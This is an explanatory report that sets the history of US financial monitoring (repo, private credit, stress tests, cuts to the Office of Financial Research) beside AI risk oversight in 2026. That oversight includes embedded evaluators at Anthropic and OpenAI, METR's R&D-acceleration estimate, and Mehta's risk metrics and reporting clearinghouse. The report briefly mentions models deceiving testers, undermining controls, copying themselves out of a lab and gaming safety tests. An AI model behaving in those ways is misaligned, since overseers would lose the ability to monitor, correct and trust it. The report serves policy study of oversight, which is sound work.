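The Treasury market came under strain again in April 2025, four months after the new repo data began. On April 2, President Trump announced tariffs much higher than investors had expected. Share prices fell sharply, and at first investors bought Treasuries. Then the ten-year yield rose from about 4 percent on April 4 to about 4.5 percent on April 11, while the dollar fell. The yield rose at close to the pace of March 2020.

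This time the Federal Reserve bought no bonds to calm the market. Trading became more expensive, but dealers kept quoting prices and repo lending held up. The Office of Financial Research's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* concluded that the market "functioned well" and that high-speed trading firms had continued to supply liquidity.

Roberto Perli, who managed the Federal Reserve's market operations, gave a more detailed account in a speech that May. Hedge funds had lost money on a different trade, buying Treasuries and hedging them with interest-rate swaps, and many got out. The basis trade stayed fairly stable. The distinction mattered because a forced unwinding of the basis trade could have required Federal Reserve purchases, whereas the market absorbed the sales from the swap trade. Officials publicly distinguished the two trades within weeks. After March 2020, researchers had taken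 more than a year to work out what hedge funds had done.

The market held up for reasons other than better monitoring. Investors had no sudden need for cash like the one the pandemic caused, and on April 9 the president suspended most of the new tariffs for 90 days. Nobody knows how the basis trade would have fared after another week of rising yields. Hedge funds' leverage has since grown, so the good result in 2025 is weak evidence that the market would withstand a larger shock.

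### Later strains in repo and private credit

In autumn 2025 repo rates climbed, as they had in September 2019. This time the Federal Reserve already had a standing facility, created in 2021, from which dealers and banks could borrow against Treasuries at a set rate. On October 31 they borrowed about $50 billion from it, then a record. Repo rates rose only about 0.3 percentage points above the rate the Federal Reserve paid on banks' reserves, compared with a jump of about 3 points in 2019. Officials treated the gradual rise as a warning, and the Federal Reserve stopped shrinking its bond holdings on December 1 and began buying Treasury bills later that month.

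They were less well prepared for trouble in private credit, meaning loans to companies from investment funds rather than banks. In September 2025 two heavily indebted firms went bankrupt: Tricolor, which lent to car buyers with weak credit, and First Brands, which made car parts. First Brands had borrowed billions of dollars that did not appear as debt on its balance sheet. Several large banks and funds had lent to one or both firms. The losses were small for the banking system, but lenders struggled to establish who had a claim on which assets.

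A year later, regulators were still building basic statistics on private credit. *Introducing Private Credit into the Financial Accounts of the United States* (Stefanescu, 2026) describes the Federal Reserve's work to add these loans to the national record of who owes what to whom. Governor Lisa Cook said on October 1, 2026, that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system at the moment, but that officials needed more information about it (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). That lack of information makes her assessment of the risks less reliable.

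In December, Federal Reserve officials warned that existing data might miss banks' indirect exposure to private credit funds and to the AI industry, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026). A bank that lends $1 billion to a credit fund reports a loan to a financial firm. If the fund lends the money to a data centre, the bank's loan depends on the data centre's income, but the bank's report does not show this.

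### Opening the stress-test models to comment

Regulators were also changing how they tested banks. On December 23, 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would make its stress tests more transparent and their results less volatile, citing changes in the law. Bank trade groups sued the next day, arguing that the Federal Reserve was setting capital requirements with models and scenarios that the public had never had a chance to comment on.

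Its decisions followed in stages:

- In April 2025 it proposed averaging each bank's results over two years.
- In October 2025 it proposed publishing its models in full and taking comments on them and on each year's scenarios. Barr, who was no longer vice chair but still a governor, voted against.
- In February 2026 it kept banks' existing stress capital buffers in place until 2027, so that it could first consider comments on the models.
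- In September 2026 it adopted both averaging and the annual comment process.

Banks have a good case on fairness, because a stress-test result can force a bank to hold billions of dollars more capital, and a bank that cannot see the model cannot show that the result is wrong. Outsiders may also find mistakes. Anyone reading the scenarios in 2022 could have pointed out that they never tested for rising rates, and a formal comment process gives such critics a way to raise the problem. But most of the people with the money and the motive to study the models work for banks, which will complain more readily about a requirement that is too high than one that is too low.

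Averaging has a similar trade-off. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 percentage points in one year's test and by 5 points in the next. Under the old rule, its buffer, before dividends are added, would rise from 3 to 5 percent at once. With averaging, it rises to 4 percent in the second year and reaches 5 percent only if the third test also shows a 5-point fall. This spares the bank half of an unjustified increase if the jump came from an error in the model, but leaves it with too little capital for an extra year if it really did take more risk.

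Full publication also makes the tests easier to game, as the Federal Reserve itself had warned. If every important change needs public comment, the models may also go out of date, as OFHEO's did. The annual comment process reduces that risk by giving the Federal Reserve a regular occasion to update its models, but staff could still avoid proposing changes that banks will fight.

SVB's failure suggests that keeping stress-test models secret does little to make up for a narrow range of scenarios. The models were still partly secret in 2022, but the test would have missed the bank's main weakness. Exploratory scenarios are more likely to find such a weakness, but they do not change a bank's required capital, so they help only if supervisors act on the results.

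### The shrinking of the Office of Financial Research

The OFR had rebuilt its staff after the cuts of 2017 to 2019. It had 188 employees in October 2024 and 205 in January 2025, according to its annual report, as quoted in *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (Kutler, 2026). By the end of September 2025 it had 109. About 30 percent of the staff had accepted deferred resignation, which offered several months' paid leave before they left the government, and others had left through ordinary turnover.

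In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to go further and effectively close the office through a provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not qualify for the budget procedure Republicans were using to pass the bill by a simple majority.

The Treasury then continued the cuts itself. The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification FY 2026* set a target of 70 employees plus two lawyers from elsewhere in the Treasury. On March 2, 2026, the office told staff that it would abolish a significant number of positions, and it expected the layoffs to take effect by mid-May, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis*. The office's budget documents count staff as full-time equivalents, which measure the work done over a whole year:

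| | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026 and 2027, planned |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center | 29 | 10 |
| Technology Center | 68 | 22 |
| Research and Analysis Center | 40 | 24 |
| Leadership, operations and support | 52 | 16 |
| Total | 189 | 72 |

The planned total is well below the 105 employees who remained after the first round of cuts in 2019. Researchers lose the smallest share of their positions, and the people who collect, clean and store the data lose about two-thirds of theirs.

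The Office of Financial Research's budget is falling more slowly than its headcount. The office spent $100.5 million in fiscal 2025 and expects to spend $85.5 million in 2026 and $62.0 million in 2027. Nearly all of the $23.5 million drop from 2026 to 2027 comes from the end of one-time costs such as severance pay, not from another round of cuts. In 2027 the office expects to spend $23.9 million on staff and $38.1 million on everything else, including contractors and purchased data.

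The Treasury's stated reason is efficiency. It plans to supply support services centrally and says that AI tools have freed employees for more valuable work. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, argued that the OFR duplicated other agencies, and supporters of closing it said that the FSOC could do its own research. The cuts also fit a wider change at the FSOC, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) described as a more "hands off" approach under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Service cited a narrower annual report, a smaller budget and no separate reports on financial stability topics up to February 2026. Bessent told Congress that regulators had been distracted by issues like climate risk and listed Treasury market resilience among the council's priorities.

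More than 50 former officials, academics and business leaders, including the former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, argued in a June 2025 letter that shrinking the OFR would be a mistake because financial crises are so costly. In January 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced a bill to set minimum budgets and staffing for the OFR and the FSOC. One OFR employee told Government Executive that the administration did not want an early warning system. The Treasury did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

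SVB's failure gives the OFR's defenders little support. The office had the equivalent of 134 full-time staff in fiscal 2023, the figures that mattered were public, and the failure was one of bank supervision. The OFR's collection of repo data is much stronger evidence for keeping the office. Other agencies had known since at least 2019 that they lacked data on this lending, and the OFR was the one that collected it. The cost argument for cutting the OFR is no stronger than it was in 2017, since bank fees fund the office and cutting it does not reduce the federal deficit.

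As in the first round of cuts, the complaint about duplication fits the OFR's research better than its data collection, yet the planned cuts fall hardest on data and technology. Existing collections can run for a while with few people, and AI may help check and clean records. But finding the next gap in the data takes people who know the markets and have time to look for it. The OFR's performance measures would not show whether it had lost those people. In fiscal 2025 it exceeded its targets, which covered whether it updated its public monitors and answered the council's questions on time.

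## How AI risks were monitored at the end of 2026

While the Treasury was shrinking its Office of Financial Research in 2026, outside evaluators were starting to work in the offices of AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, let them study frontier AI, the most capable general models of the time, including some unavailable to the public. The evaluators wanted to know, for example, whether a model might deceive the people supervising it and how much AI was speeding up the development of its successors. Unlike bank supervisors, they had no legal right to be there and could work only on terms the companies accepted.

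The four questions about financial crises also apply to AI risks: who had the data, who gave warnings, how well anyone could analyse a sudden problem, and who could act.

### The access of embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It compared the team to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

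METR resembles a bank examiner more in its access than in its authority. An examiner can demand a bank's records and works for an agency that can order the bank to change. METR cannot compel Anthropic to do anything, though it can publish its conclusions, which examiners normally cannot.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

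| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
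| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce's staff can study at least one model that only OpenAI employees use, and can read the raw reasoning that models write before they answer. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions before publication. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. If it found that one had deceived its testers, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings.

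Apollo's agreement has a different restriction. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors can say publicly how such limits affected their conclusions, so readers should at least learn where evidence is missing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they had less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. On December 4, less than three weeks after the pilots were announced, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's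 complaint that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users or whether safeguards would catch them.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's first major report on Anthropic's research speed shows the uses and limits of this kind of access. If AI does more of the work of building new models, each generation could arrive sooner, leaving less time to find its dangers. METR therefore tried to measure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup was due to AI.

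The work took from August 12 to October 29 and used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records on computing power, training and test scores. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models themselves.

Much of the published evidence comes from an index that combines a model's scores on many standard tests. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores on this index rose before and after October 2025. Its main estimate was that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date.

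| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, so the wider range in the second row is a better guide to how much the estimate could change. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible reasons why the estimate is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

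In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of the speed-up in their own work, at around 12 times. METR gave these estimates little weight, and even accurate ones would not measure how much faster the company was progressing. If a project takes ten days of staff work followed by ten days of computing, making the staff work 12 times faster cuts the total from 20 days to almost 11, so the project finishes less than twice as fast.

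METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

Access to internal data mattered even for interpreting test scores. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the scores of public models alone are consistent with a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate, but adding the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration more likely. An outsider who tracked only product launches could have missed this evidence.

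Most of the other important evidence is secret. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

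Anthropic's reason is plausible, and helping rivals go faster could add to the danger. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders cannot judge which redactions were necessary. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. After the 2009 bank stress test, investors could compare officials' loss estimates with their own. In this case, outsiders can dispute the test scores but have to trust METR on the rest.

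### Company reports and government tests

Anthropic's own risk reports had been more reassuring. The public version of its August 2026 report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate of this speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

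In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an earlier review of the report's February edition, published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Both reviews show the value of letting an outsider read the private version of a report.

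They also came late. The August report covered events up to July 15, and METR published its review on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, it made about as much progress in those weeks as it previously would have in thirty-two. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done.

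METR has also tried comparing companies at one point in time. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR received access to four companies' most capable internal models and information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

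Governments also test models, through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model shortly before release can be too late, because a company may use the model internally long before then, and it can do harm there. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants embedded access, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the point about timing holds for any tester who sees only the finished model.

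The European Union's AI Act makes some warnings compulsory. Since August 2025, companies with the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
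- fifteen days for most other serious harm

These deadlines are much shorter than the 60 days large hedge funds have for regular filings. But the duty applies after something has gone wrong. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its laboratory, before anyone has used it to do harm, would normally have no serious incident to report.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said that they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US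 standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies planned to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

On December 2, before the public knew why, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The British agency saw no immediate threat either.

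Governments could check this warning more easily than officials could value Lehman's property in 2008, because experts can test whether a mathematical attack works. Finding out who depends on the weak algorithms is harder. Suppose a bank has 1,000 computer systems and 50 of them use a weak algorithm. Unless the bank knows which algorithm is weak, it can't repair those 50 first and has to work through all 1,000 or guess.

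Naming the algorithms would also have shown attackers which ones to target. Withholding the details seems justified for a while, since organisations can move to the newer standards without them. But investors also had to guess which algorithms were affected. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

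The companies found the problem and chose whom to tell. Governments responded quickly once they knew, but this does not show that they would have found it themselves.

### What the White House accord requires

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general). The companies pledged, among other things, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On December 3 the White House set deadlines, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

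The companies are therefore supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can start by learning how a company works, but cannot yet check it against the new standards.

All these commitments are voluntary promises to the president, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. OpenAI says its embedded assessments are part of keeping its promise, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. But a six-week study of one set of tests is much narrower than an audit of a company's safety controls.

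The embedded assessors cannot delay a release or make a company fix the problems they find. They can publish a criticism or, in Transluce's case, take it to the board's safety committee. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the evidence missing from METR's public report. In Europe, the AI Act allows the European Commission to demand information from the makers of powerful models and to fine them. Under the act's original timetable, those powers took effect in August 2026.

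### Risks to finance from AI

Central banks and financial regulators mainly study how AI could cause losses or disruption at financial firms, whereas METR and Apollo study what the models themselves might do. The two overlap in cybersecurity, since a flaw in cryptography could affect banks too. The Financial Stability Board also noted in 2024 that AI systems acting outside legal or ethical limits could harm financial stability.

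The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes this monitoring as "still at an early stage". The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses in all, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on the use of AI, usually through occasional surveys that firms could decline to answer. They also defined AI differently, which makes the results hard to compare. They knew less about the vulnerabilities themselves:

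| Vulnerability | How authorities monitored it |
|---|---|
| Reliance on a few outside providers | Many asked firms about their use of outside AI products, but few asked how critical these were |
| Firms making similar decisions at the same time | Few collected any data |
| Cyberattacks | Many collected reports of cyber incidents in general, including those involving AI |
| Faulty models, poor data or weak oversight | Many asked firms about their controls |

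Reliance on a few providers is difficult to measure because AI products have several layers. Suppose ten banks each buy credit software from a different supplier, and eight of those suppliers run it on the same company's model. A survey that covered only direct suppliers would find ten different companies, even though a failure of the shared model would leave eight banks without their software on the same day.

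The *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November by the European Central Bank (ECB), focuses more on how AI is financed. Share prices depend on very ambitious forecasts of AI companies' earnings, and the companies are taking on more debt. Circular financing also makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's chips. The chip maker would then record $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The ECB thought banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, but could suffer losses through their links to investment funds and other non-banks.

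On November 16, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave a speech about *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). It was his fourth speech in a year to focus entirely on AI. The Federal Reserve's stability report that month sorted vulnerabilities into four groups. High prices for AI shares and heavy borrowing by AI companies fit into these groups, but banks' reliance on the same AI provider does not fit neatly into any of them.

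## Applying the financial record to AI

American regulators built most of their data collections, stress tests and committees only after the 2008 crisis. Some researchers want governments and AI companies to build equivalents before an AI emergency, and a few have adapted particular banking rules to AI.

### The case for building capacity early

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the main general case for building more AI tools that could reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Examples are software that forecasts new dangers or checks whether countries are keeping to a treaty. Forethought accepts that the market would produce many of these tools anyway, and that extra effort might bring some forward by only weeks or months. But while AI is improving quickly, a few weeks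 can determine whether a tool arrives before the threat it addresses. Suppose models that can break into power grids will arrive in May, and a tool that detects their attacks in June. Extra work that brings the tool forward to April would give it to defenders before the models arrive.

Much of the preparation is ordinary work, such as collecting examples for future AI systems to learn from, agreeing on how to grade a tool's results, and getting institutions ready to adopt it. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) adds that people should trust a forecasting tool because of its track record, which is a reason to start building that record before the tool is very good.

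Mengesha (2026) similarly argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies and governments should agree on emergency procedures for AI before a crisis. Otherwise, they may have their most important conversations for the first time during one. People in nuclear safety and public health developed their emergency procedures over decades, partly by learning from accidents, but AI accidents could be worse and leave less time to respond.

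Applied to a monitoring office, these arguments depend on four premises, each of which financial history can test.

| Premise | A financial episode that tests it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can build data channels in days | In early September 2008 a Federal Reserve economist drafted a letter asking Lehman for its derivatives data, and Lehman failed within two weeks. |
| Officials use the capacity they have built | In June 2008 the New York Fed measured Lehman's shortage of cash, but no agency made the firm fix it. |
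| The next crisis resembles the one they prepared for | The main stress-test scenarios for 2022 and 2023 had very low interest rates, and Silicon Valley Bank failed after rates rose. |
| Capacity survives quiet years | The Office of Financial Research lost more than half of its staff between 2017 and 2019. |

The first premise holds up best, though supervisors did collect loan details from nineteen banks within weeks in 2009. They could do so because they already had examiners and a legal right to the records. The need for legal access helps to answer an objection Forethought raises, that some work done now will soon be obsolete because AI will do it cheaply. This may well be true of software for analysing data, but a better AI system can't analyse records that a company has no duty to hand over.

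The second premise is weaker. *Stress Testing Governance*, a law review article, collects exercises that did little to improve readiness. It reports that American agencies role-played a pandemic spreading from China the year before COVID-19, and a hurricane hitting New Orleans months before Hurricane Katrina. Officials had chosen almost exactly the right scenarios but failed to act on what they had learned.

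Officials can prepare for several different crises in case the third premise is wrong. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) lists multiple scenarios among the features of a good bank stress test. Forethought imagines software that would run a scenario hundreds of times, with AI playing each of the people and organisations involved. It also warns that biases in the AI that referees these simulations would affect the results of every run.

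On the fourth point, Mengesha expects AI monitoring to decay in the same way as financial monitoring. Without steady funding, staff stop keeping indicators up to date and only check them periodically, which is not enough to warn anyone.

The financial record therefore supports securing data and legal access early. It gives much less reason to expect a monitoring office to be used or to last unless someone has a duty to act on its findings and its funding is protected.

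### Plans filed before an emergency

Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" to deal with the problem of unused warnings. It would work as follows:

1. An independent panel writes a library of scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan for every relevant scenario. A plan states what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it has set aside.
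3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
4. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios need changing.

Comparing plans could have helped in September 2008, when a British rule on shareholder votes obstructed Barclays's purchase of Lehman. A registry that included a scenario for selling an investment bank to a foreign buyer might have revealed the problem months earlier. Comparing plans could also reveal that an AI company intends to switch off a faulty model within an hour, while a hospital's plan assumes that the model will keep running for a day.

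Filing a plan is easy, and a company may not follow it. Mengesha suggests that organisations post bonds, which they would lose if a trigger occurred and they did nothing. Organisations with good plans could also get access to public computing power or government contracts. But someone would have to decide whether an ambiguous event had met the trigger, and a company about to lose a large bond would have a strong incentive to argue that it had not.

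### Mehta's clearinghouse for reports

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) is the most detailed adaptation of banking rules to AI. Mehta argues that existing AI safety policies resemble microprudential bank supervision because they address one model or release at a time. Nobody monitors risks that build up across several companies. The proposal covers models that AI companies use internally because these are often the most capable and few rules apply to them.

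The first half of the proposal is a system for passing on warnings, adapted from a 2024 plan by the Federation of American Scientists:

1. A company's testers, an outside researcher or a government evaluator files a report in a standard format. It may concern a dangerous ability, signs that a model is escaping human control, a security breach, or a flaw such as a hidden backdoor.
2. A government clearinghouse ranks the report by severity and checks whether other companies have the same problem.
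3. It sends the report to a working group on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage.
4. The group follows a plan written in advance, such as disconnecting a model from the network. It takes extreme cases to the National Security Council.

In the American version, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would handle the technical work. Neither agency can currently require such reports, so Mehta would begin with a voluntary pilot.

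The clearinghouse would be most useful for connecting incidents. If the same trick gets past the safeguards of models at two companies, each company sees only its own incident, but the clearinghouse could recognize a weakness that may affect the whole industry. American regulators had the same problem in 1998, when each held some information about Long-Term Capital Management and none thought it important enough to share. A standard form would make sharing easier, but under a voluntary scheme each company would still decide what was worth reporting.

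### Three measures of a model's risk

The second half of the proposal copies the way bank rules require more capital for riskier assets. Mehta scores each model on three measures, and a worse score brings stricter controls and more testing.

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective amount of computing used to train the model. A is its autonomy, and R is its reach into other systems and users. Both range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely used model in the industry. A powerful model isolated from other systems and users would otherwise score close to zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum value of R for very capable models.

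Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly people have tried to make the model misbehave. For each group of testers, multiply the hours worked by two weights, then add up the results:

CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

The independence weight is at most 1. The access weight is 1 for testers who can examine the model's inner workings, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those with generous access through an ordinary interface, and 0.2 for those with basic access. These values are placeholders until a pilot can produce better ones.

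The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model follows its rules on a standard set of hostile prompts and long tasks. Mehta gives no exact formula.

### The paper's worked example

The example in Mehta's paper is an invented model that about 400 researchers use inside an AI company. The company trained it with 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The model can use many tools, which gives it an autonomy of 0.70. Its reach is only 0.15, but it can write code into a system that feeds the company's products. Its ECAR is therefore:

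3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so evaluators estimate its autonomy at between 0.55 and 0.85 and its reach at between 0.10 and 0.25. The rules require them to use the top of each range, which raises the ECAR to 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the limited disclosure has moved the model into that tier.

Three groups have tested the model:

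| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| An outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and an ARS of at least 0.75. The model has 588 hours and an ARS of 0.62, because its good behaviour weakens during long tasks. The company must restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing code into the product system until after an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation.

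The ECAR in this example depends heavily on judgement. Using the bottom of both ranges gives 1.65 × 10²⁵, about a quarter of the figure that the rules use. The testing measure also has a loophole, because the formula alone lets a company make up for a lack of outsiders by using more of its own staff. The company here is 412 weighted hours short, which its own team could supply with about 1,370 more hours of work. Mehta would reduce the credit for repeated tests and separately require an independent evaluation.

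Companies could also argue for low autonomy and reach scores, as banks have used favourable models to lower their risk-weighted assets. International rules now limit how far banks can do this. If the standard method gives $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a bank cannot use its own models to reduce the figure below $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring AI models, and would have companies publish both their own score and the standard one so that outsiders could see the difference.

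### The surge index and designated companies

Mehta's Capability Surge Index is modelled on the credit-to-GDP gap, which compares a country's debts with their long-term trend. The index measures how fast the combined ECAR of the leading companies is rising. It also includes two faster signals: whether models have crossed preset thresholds for dangerous abilities, and how quickly their scores on standard tasks are improving. When the index rose, regulators would decide whether to tighten controls and would have to explain their decision publicly. Controls would relax when progress slowed, which Mehta thinks would help the system survive changes of government.

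Economists could test the credit gap on past banking crises, but nobody can test the surge index this way because there is no comparable record of AI crises. Another problem is that ECAR scores each model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous model. If every model in the industry became twice as autonomous in six months while computing and reach stayed the same, the autonomy scores would not change, and neither would the combined ECAR, which is the main part of the index. The two faster signals might still show the increase.

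The index covers only "systemically important AI institutions", companies whose failure or compromise would harm the wider AI industry. These companies would face the strictest rules, with few rules for small projects. This approach is based on the tougher supervision of the world's most important banks and the American power to designate non-bank firms as systemically important. The American precedent is discouraging, since none of the four designated firms was still designated by the end of 2018. If an AI company overturned its designation in court, the surge index could fall even though nothing had become safer.

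### Lessons from bank stress tests

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, law professor Judge studied bank stress tests for a Microsoft project on how other fields test for danger. Judge credits the public money behind the 2009 test for its rigour, since regulators hesitate to reveal bad news unless they can contain the consequences.

An agency that tests AI models could face the same temptation. If a widely used model might help people make a weapon, and nobody could withdraw or repair it, the agency would have a reason to test it less thoroughly or describe the result vaguely. The remedy can be technical rather than financial. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI could warn of weaknesses in cryptography in December 2026 because organisations had newer standards to switch to.

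Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025), an overview of eight such case studies, reports that early design choices are hard to undo. Banks ran their own stress tests in the 1990s, and supervisors later built on those methods. Similarly, a law could start from the terms that AI companies now negotiate with embedded assessors, including limits on what the assessors may publish.

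Microsoft also groups bank stress tests with methods that mainly produce information about risk rather than trigger enforcement. That is true of the exploratory scenarios, but the main American test determines how much capital each bank must hold. An AI company has much more reason to game a test that can delay a product than one that only provides information.

Publishing the Federal Reserve's stress-test models "converts a test into a syllabus", according to a commentary from Informa Connect. American Action Forum's *The evolution of bank stress testing* notes that banks may all adjust to the same scenario. If all AI companies trained their models to pass the same safety tests, the models could share the same untested weaknesses. A changing set of private tests would reduce this danger and be harder to game, but outsiders would be less able to check the testers.

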